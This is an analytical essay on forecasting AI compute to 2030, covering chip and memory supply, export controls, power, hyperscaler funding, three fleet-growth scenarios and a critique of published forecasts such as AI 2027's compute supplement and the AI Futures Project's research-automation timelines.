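A sponsored article in The Information goes further and calls capital the real bottleneck. It features executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, which rent out AI chips and constantly need to raise money. Their remarks give the headline little support. CoreWeave's Nick Robbins said that markets will always finance contracts with creditworthy customers. Lambda's finance chief called the difficulty "more of a choreography problem", because data centers take years to build and customers arrive sooner.

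Scarce chips and high rental prices suggest that Epoch AI was right about 2026, and the orders already placed should sustain growth through most of 2027. Money is a more serious threat to growth in 2028, when hyperscalers may need outside funds for almost half of their capex. Funding could also run short much faster than anything else in the supply chain, because lenders can stop making new loans within weeks, while factories and power plants change slowly. A forecast should therefore treat a funding crisis as a separate scenario instead of slightly lowering the growth rate every year.

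### Export controls and the Horinger site

American export controls limit which chips and chip parts companies can sell to China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100e, so the Huawei data center would have about 105,000, roughly what Colossus 1 had in September 2024.

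Comparing Colossus 2 with Horinger exaggerates the difference between the United States and China. Colossus 2 has 14 times the capacity of Horinger, but the United States has received about 7 times as much AI compute as China since 2022. China can spread its chips over more sites, and its companies can rent capacity abroad.

The export controls have mostly changed who gets the world's supply of HBM. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new controls blocked those sales. American chip designers then used nearly all of the world's HBM in the second half of 2025. As long as memory is the bottleneck, stacks that China can't buy go into chips for buyers elsewhere, so a forecast of world compute needs little adjustment for the controls. A forecast for Chinese developers needs a large adjustment, which would shrink if the US relaxed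 the controls or China made more HBM itself.

Rules that directly limited AI development could slow the growth. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation and a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons growth might depart from its trend.

### What the 2024 study got right and wrong

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow by the end of the decade. Its overall estimate was about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

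| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | Looser than expected |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Looser in volume, but now the main limit |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Untested |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Untested |

The study's biggest error was about power. It used utilities' forecasts, an assumption the researchers correctly called conservative. Those forecasts implied about 30 gigawatts for AI data centers in the United States by 2030. The 42 million H100e likely to be running worldwide at the end of 2026 will need about 40 gigawatts if they use as much power per H100e as OpenAI's capacity did in 2025. If 72% of them are in the United States, the country will have reached 30 gigawatts about four years early.

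Chip production also beat expectations. TSMC had planned to expand packaging by 60% a year through 2026, which would have given about 87,000 wafers a month instead of the 130,000 now estimated. The study estimated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100e, and assumed that one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply. The world's supply would therefore have to reach about 100 million H100e, a total that chipmakers should pass in 2027.

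Chips are still scarce because demand grew even faster. The study correctly identified packaging and HBM as the bottlenecks, but it treated logic as plentiful because AI chips used so little of it. That assumption held in 2025 but is no longer safe.

No training run has come close to the other two limits, data and latency. The indexed web holds roughly 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 160 times as large as Grok 4's. Latency is a limit because a model's layers have to run one after another, so each training step takes a minimum time no matter how many chips share it. This would stop growth only at far larger scales.

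The study did not thoroughly analyze whether investors would pay, which is now the hardest part to judge. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. On a log scale, that slowdown would reduce growth of 5× a year to between 1.5× and 1.7×. Starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, growth of about 3× a year is enough to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. If the largest run grows 2.5× a year, the recent growth rate of chip sales, it will reach about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP by then.

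## Building a forecast and testing published ones

Chipmakers will have sold about 53 million H100e by the end of 2026, 33 million of them during that year. To extend this total to 2030, a forecaster has to choose a growth rate for each year's sales and then check whether buyers could pay for that many chips.

### Three paths to 2030

On the steady path, yearly sales keep growing 2.5×, the rate You found for the period since 2024.

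On the slowdown path, sales grow 2.2× in 2027, the middle of the range that spending plans suggest. They grow 1.9× in 2028, about what TSMC's packaging plans allow. The growth rate after that, 1.6× a year, is a guess.

On the flat path, sales also grow 2.2× in 2027, but spending then stops rising. Sales still grow 1.4× a year after that because, adjusted for inflation, a dollar buys about 40% more 8-bit compute each year.

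The arithmetic for the slowdown path, in millions of H100e, starts like this:

2027: 33 × 2.2 ≈ 73 sold, so the fleet is 53 + 73 = 126

2028: 73 × 1.9 ≈ 138 sold, so the fleet is 126 + 138 = 264

Each year's growth in spending is the growth in sales divided by the 1.4× gain in price-performance. Four hyperscalers are on course to spend $750–770 billion in 2026, a little above the $725 billion that Tomales Bay Capital expected in May in *The Compute Arms Race* (2026). Including Oracle, the total is about $800 billion. The table gives the fleet in millions of H100e, with the year's hyperscaler spending in 2026 dollars in brackets.

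| End of year | Steady | Slowdown | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 ($0.8 trillion) | 53 ($0.8 trillion) | 53 ($0.8 trillion) |
| 2027 | 136 ($1.4 trillion) | 126 ($1.3 trillion) | 126 ($1.3 trillion) |
| 2028 | 342 ($2.6 trillion) | 264 ($1.7 trillion) | 227 ($1.3 trillion) |
| 2029 | 857 ($4.6 trillion) | 484 ($2.0 trillion) | 370 ($1.3 trillion) |
| 2030 | 2,150 ($8.1 trillion) | 837 ($2.2 trillion) | 569 ($1.3 trillion) |

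The totals don't subtract retired chips, but doing so would make little difference. Even if owners had scrapped every chip sold before 2027, the flat path's fleet in 2030 would be only 9% smaller.

Even on the flat path, the fleet grows to 11 times its size in four years. A funding crisis could push spending below the flat path. If spending halved in 2028 and stayed at that level, the fleet would still reach about 350 million H100e by 2030, more than six times its size at the end of 2026.

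### Which paths could anyone pay for?

The steady path fails this test. Even if price-performance improved 1.49× a year, spending would have to grow about 70% a year. At that rate, hyperscaler capex would grow about 14-fold (1.7⁵) between 2025 and 2030, from nearly $500 billion to about $7 trillion. Five companies would then be spending the equivalent of roughly 6% of the world's current economic output a year.

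In 2026 the hyperscalers' operating cash flow roughly equals their capex, at about $0.8 trillion. If it grows 23% a year, it will reach about $1.8 trillion in 2030. The hyperscalers would then need more than $6 trillion of outside money in that year alone on the steady path, and about $0.4 trillion on the slowdown path. If cash flow grows only 10% a year, as it did in the third quarter of 2026, they would need about $1.1 trillion on the slowdown path, which is a large but not absurd amount.

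The power these fleets would need is a second check on the forecast. The capacity OpenAI added in 2025 held about 1,040 H100e per megawatt. If that figure improves 1.4× a year, the fleets of 2030 would need roughly 520 gigawatts on the steady path, 250 on the slowdown path and 190 on the flat path. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* cites a 2025 projection of 435 gigawatts by 2030 from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes somewhat slower growth.

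The slowdown path is the best central forecast. The steady path is still reasonable for 2027 and barely possible for 2028. After that, it would require AI revenue to grow far faster than anyone has shown it can, so a forecaster should label it as a scenario in which AI has already transformed the economy.

Sales figures won't distinguish the paths before 2028. The paths differ by only about 10 million H100e in 2027, which is less than the uncertainty in the estimates, but their sales in 2028 are 206, 138 and 102 million. Small errors also compound, so a forecaster whose growth factor is 15% too high every year will overestimate sales in 2030 by a factor of 1.75.

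### What the fleets could do

If models, request lengths and the share of chips serving users stayed the same, the volume of service would grow in proportion to the fleet. Li found that the capacity to serve agents has been growing faster than compute, so this estimate is probably too low for them.

If a fifth of the slowdown path's 837 million H100e serves customers, that share could run roughly 67 to 335 million agents at once. This estimate assumes that a GB300, which counts as 2.5 H100e, can run perhaps one to five agents on the most capable models, or 0.4 to 2 agents per H100e.

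Capability takes another step. If effective compute grew 15× a year while the ECI rose 14 points, each tenfold increase was worth about 12 points. The gain over four years is then

ECI gain ≈ 12 × (log₁₀ of fleet growth + log₁₀ of improvement in methods)

This assumes that the leading developers keep a constant share of the world's chips and use a constant share of those for R&D. In the low case, progress in methods slows in proportion to compute growth. In the high case, methods keep improving 3× a year, or 81-fold over four years. The fleet grows 15.8-fold on the slowdown path, so the high case gives 12 × (1.20 + 1.91), or about 37 points.

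The forecast starts from an ECI of 170, the value Epoch AI's trend will reach at the end of 2026. The actual record is 174, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point.

| Path | Volume of service in 2030 (end of 2026 = 1) | ECI gain | ECI in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 40 | 32–42 | 202–212 |
| Slowdown | 16 | 24–37 | 194–207 |
| Flat | 11 | 21–35 | 191–205 |

The steady path provides almost four times as much service as the flat one, but their capability ranges overlap. The fleet matters most for forecasting the volume of AI work, but methods matter at least as much as the fleet for forecasting how capable the best model will be.

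The record rose 24 points in the 15 months between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. On the slowdown path, it would rise by another 1 to 1.5 times that amount over four years. This range is cautious because it leaves out AI speeding up its own research. If that speedup kept the record rising 14 points a year, it would reach 226 by the end of 2030.

### Scoring the AI 2027 compute forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within three years. One of its supplements, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), predicted that the world's AI compute would grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, or about 2.25× a year.

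The starting point was about right. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold roughly 7 million H100e by the end of 2024 and sold another 2.7 million in the next quarter. The table compares the later years, using the slowdown path for 2027. The "Running" figures assume that chips take a quarter to install.

| End of year | Dean's forecast | Sold | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million | 16 million |
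| 2026 | 40 million | 53 million | 42 million |
| 2027 | 100 million | 126 million | about 100 million |

Dean forecast the compute "available" in the world, which could mean chips running or chips sold. The forecast has been almost exact for running chips. For chips sold, it will be about 25% too low for 2026, and sales will pass 100 million around September 2027, a few months earlier than forecast.

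A difference in units makes the forecast look slightly more accurate than it was. Dean's H100e multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, which gives a higher count to chips with very fast 4-bit arithmetic. A GB300 would count as about 3.75 in that unit instead of 2.5, so the real fleet exceeded the forecast by more than the table shows.

By modeling the supply chain, Dean made a more accurate forecast than extrapolating past sales would have. Dean's figures for 2024 were a stock of 8.5 million and yearly sales of 5 million. Assuming that sales would keep growing 3.3× a year, the trend since 2022, would have led to a forecast of about 80 million for the end of 2026, which is 50% too high.

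The model had two parts. Chips would deliver 1.35× more compute per unit of silicon each year, and factories would produce 1.65× more silicon area:

1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.2

Dean expected packaging and memory capacity to double each year, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. Packaging capacity nearly doubled in both 2025 and 2026, and compute per wafer rose 1.34× in 2026, almost exactly what Dean expected from better chips. The forecast therefore seems to have been too low mostly because of the division by 1.2, which was a reasonable precaution but turned out to be wrong.

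Buyers also spent more than Dean expected. The forecast was for $600 billion of AI data center spending in 2026 and 25 million new H100e, or $24,000 each. Hyperscaler capex of $800 billion for 33 million H100e also comes to about $24,000 each. The match is partly luck, since capex covers other things and some chips go to other buyers, but it suggests that Dean underestimated budgets more than prices.

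Other parts came out worse:

- Dean forecast 29 gigawatts of power demand for 2026. The running fleet will need about 40, because each H100e uses more power than the 700 watts Dean assumed.
- Dean thought wafers were very unlikely to limit production before 2028, but TSMC's most advanced processes were short by late 2026.
- Dean had xAI adding 1.3 million H100e in 2025. Its successor, SpaceXAI, had only about 0.62 million in total at the end of that year.

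Dean expected wafer supply to become the limit after 2027, slowing growth in chip production to about 1.25× a year. With the same 1.35× gain from better chips, sales would grow 1.7× a year. The slowdown path also averages 1.7× from 2028 to 2030, so two different approaches give about the same growth rate, though neither has been tested yet.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their own scenario, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. Compute growth was mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest training run. They guessed, with very wide uncertainty, that no developer had used substantially more training compute than GPT-4.5 did. The scenario had also predicted a top score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software,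 but the best model had reached 74.5%.

A good forecast of the chip fleet did not produce a good forecast of training runs or benchmark scores. Forecasting either one required further assumptions, which were weaker than those about chips.

### An early warning of a stall

In 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued that the growth OpenAI had measured up to 2018 couldn't continue. They expected cost, chip supply and the difficulty of running very large systems to limit that growth.

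They were right about that trend. The largest training run in OpenAI's analysis, for DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, took about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. If compute had kept growing 11.5× a year, the largest run would have reached about 10³¹ FLOP by July 2025. Renting H100s for it at $2 an hour each would have cost around $22 trillion, nearly a fifth of the world's yearly output. Grok 4, released that month, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 20,000 times less.

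But growth only slowed, and training compute has still grown 5× a year since 2020. Anyone who took the warning to mean that compute would soon stop driving progress would have failed to predict most of what followed. It is much easier to show that a growth rate can't last than to show what growth will follow it.

Methods have caused bigger forecasting errors than hardware. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers would be able to afford to train transformative AI, using assumptions about spending, chip prices and methods. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the writer Scott Alexander, who found Cotra close on spending and on compute per dollar. On methods, Cotra had expected about 30% improvement a year, mainly on the strength of one paper about image recognition, and Alexander put the real figure at 200%.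 Over five years, the gap between 1.3× and 3× multiplies to

(3 / 1.3)⁵ ≈ 65

A forecast with perfect hardware figures would still have put effective compute 65 times too low.

### Trends to 2030

Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* extended the trends in compute, spending and benchmark scores and examined whether anything would stop them. It concluded that scaling could probably continue, and Epoch AI still says the trends "appear set to continue through 2030".

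The report's forecasts of AI capabilities in mathematics already look too cautious. It predicted that by 2030 AI would help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs. By September 2026, OpenAI's models had found the Navier–Stokes proof and formalized it.

The spending trend is harder to accept. Epoch AI's figures of 2.5× growth in new compute and 1.49× growth in price-performance imply $7 trillion of capex in 2030. The trends can continue together for another year or two, but continuing for four would require a source of money that doesn't yet exist.

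### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project uses compute to forecast when AI will take over research. Its model estimates when a developer will have enough effective compute to build an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the developer would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

Nobody knows how much effective compute that takes. The first version of the model estimated it from METR's time horizon, by assuming the horizon an Automated Coder would have. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calls this method serviceable but very weak, partly because it isn't clear that any finite horizon is the right one.

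In August they added a method they preferred, which uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. They estimate how long uplift minus one takes to double, then extend that trend. For example, an uplift of 1.5 would become 2 after one doubling and 3 after two.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November, moved the group's dates much earlier. All its members now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even the member who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

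Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They translate this into a 1.7× speed-up due to AI, which matches 80% of a doubling on a log scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that speed-up by November.

They then forecast the date in several ways:

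| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7× speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's R&D is automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Exponential trend in uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

The methods' agreement is less convincing than it seems, because most of them use recent evidence about how much AI speeds up research, and much of that evidence comes from one company. A single error could shift several of their estimates together. METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3× to 3×. At 1.3×, with the same 80% share, AI's contribution falls to about 1.2×.

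Owen and Bye's October test is evidence against the forecast, because the models fell far short of a recent human-designed training method. The test covered only one task, but a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to be good at inventing methods. The record ECI score jumped in November, which is consistent with the update, but one jump is weak support for such a bold forecast.

The group's dates have also moved a lot. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Swings of a year or more within a few months show that these forecasts should carry wide uncertainty. Research automation in 2027 deserves a serious probability, though a forecaster who isn't persuaded by METR's estimate has reason to set that probability lower than the group does.

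### How much a compute slowdown would delay

Slower growth in the chip fleet would not delay this scenario much. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that AI would need 1.5 years to go from an Automated Coder to beating top experts at nearly everything. In Gan's model, compute grows 4× a year and the pace of research rises with the square root of compute.

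If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the research effort that builds up in *T* years is proportional to

(*g*^(*T*/2) − 1) / (½ ln *g*)

With *g* = 4 and *T* = 1.5, this comes to 2.64. A developer whose compute doubles each year, about the average on the slowdown path, reaches the same total in 1.9 years. A developer whose compute doesn't grow takes 2.6 years, so in this model freezing the fleet would delay the outcome by a little over a year.

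That result depends on the assumed square root and on research productivity rising tenfold along the way. If experiments limit research more tightly, compute matters more. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found a similar delay using a different method. When they allowed for slower growth in training compute and staff, their projected takeoff moved from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

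### When capability and effects separate

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will determine how quickly AI has effects.

The AI Futures Project's dates are about what AI can do, so this doesn't directly contradict them. An AI could beat top experts at nearly every task in December 2027 while most offices still worked much as before. The disagreement is about what happens next, which depends partly on the size of the fleet.

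By the cautious estimate for the end of 2027, the world's AI chips could supply the working hours of 14 to 70 million full-time employees, fewer than the number of knowledge workers in the United States. Even if every company reorganized immediately, there would not be enough chips to replace those workers with agents running at human speed. The same chips could do much more work if agents finished a day's work in minutes.

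By 2030 the fleet on the slowdown path would be almost seven times larger. A shortage of chips would then explain less of any delay in AI's effects, and the speed at which organizations change would matter more. Programmers at companies such as Uber have shown how fast that change can happen. It may take much longer for work that software can't check.

### Errors that recur

The most common mistake is to extend a growth rate without checking the inputs it would require. Training compute has grown 5× a year. Extending that well-measured trend to the end of 2030 gives a training run of about 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, or 7,000 times as much as Grok 4. A 90-day run of that size would need about 700 million H100e, more than four fifths of all the chips that would be sold by then on the slowdown path.

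Matching growth rates can mislead forecasters. *METR time horizons now 10x year* observed that time horizons, effective compute and AI companies' revenue were all growing about tenfold a year, but warned that this could be a coincidence. Anthropic's revenue growth has since slowed to 47% a quarter, or 4.7× a year. Anyone using revenue to predict time horizons would now have to either forecast a sudden slowdown in capability growth or conclude that the two no longer grow at the same rate.

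Counting hardware gains twice is a harder mistake to spot. H100e already includes the extra speed of newer chips, so multiplying its 2.5× annual growth by a 1.49× annual gain in price-performance wrongly gives 3.7×. After four years, this mistake makes the forecast nearly five times too high.

Dean avoided a subtler version of this error. He expected Nvidia's Rubin chip to be six times as fast as the H100, but 2.4 times as large. He counted only the remaining factor of 2.5 as an efficiency gain, because his forecast for growth in silicon area already included the larger chips. Using the full factor of six would have raised the growth forecast from 2.2× a year to 3×, and the total for the end of 2027 from 100 million H100e to about 200 million.

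The last error is to treat the volume of service as a measure of capability. Dean's forecast has the leading company running about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027. That is equivalent to 50 million copies at human speed, which is within Li and Bye's range of 33 to 167 million agents for the whole world's fleet at the same date. But the company in Dean's forecast could outthink every laboratory on Earth, while Li and Bye's fleet would provide a very large supply of today's agents. That difference comes entirely from what each copy can do, which no number of chips can provide.
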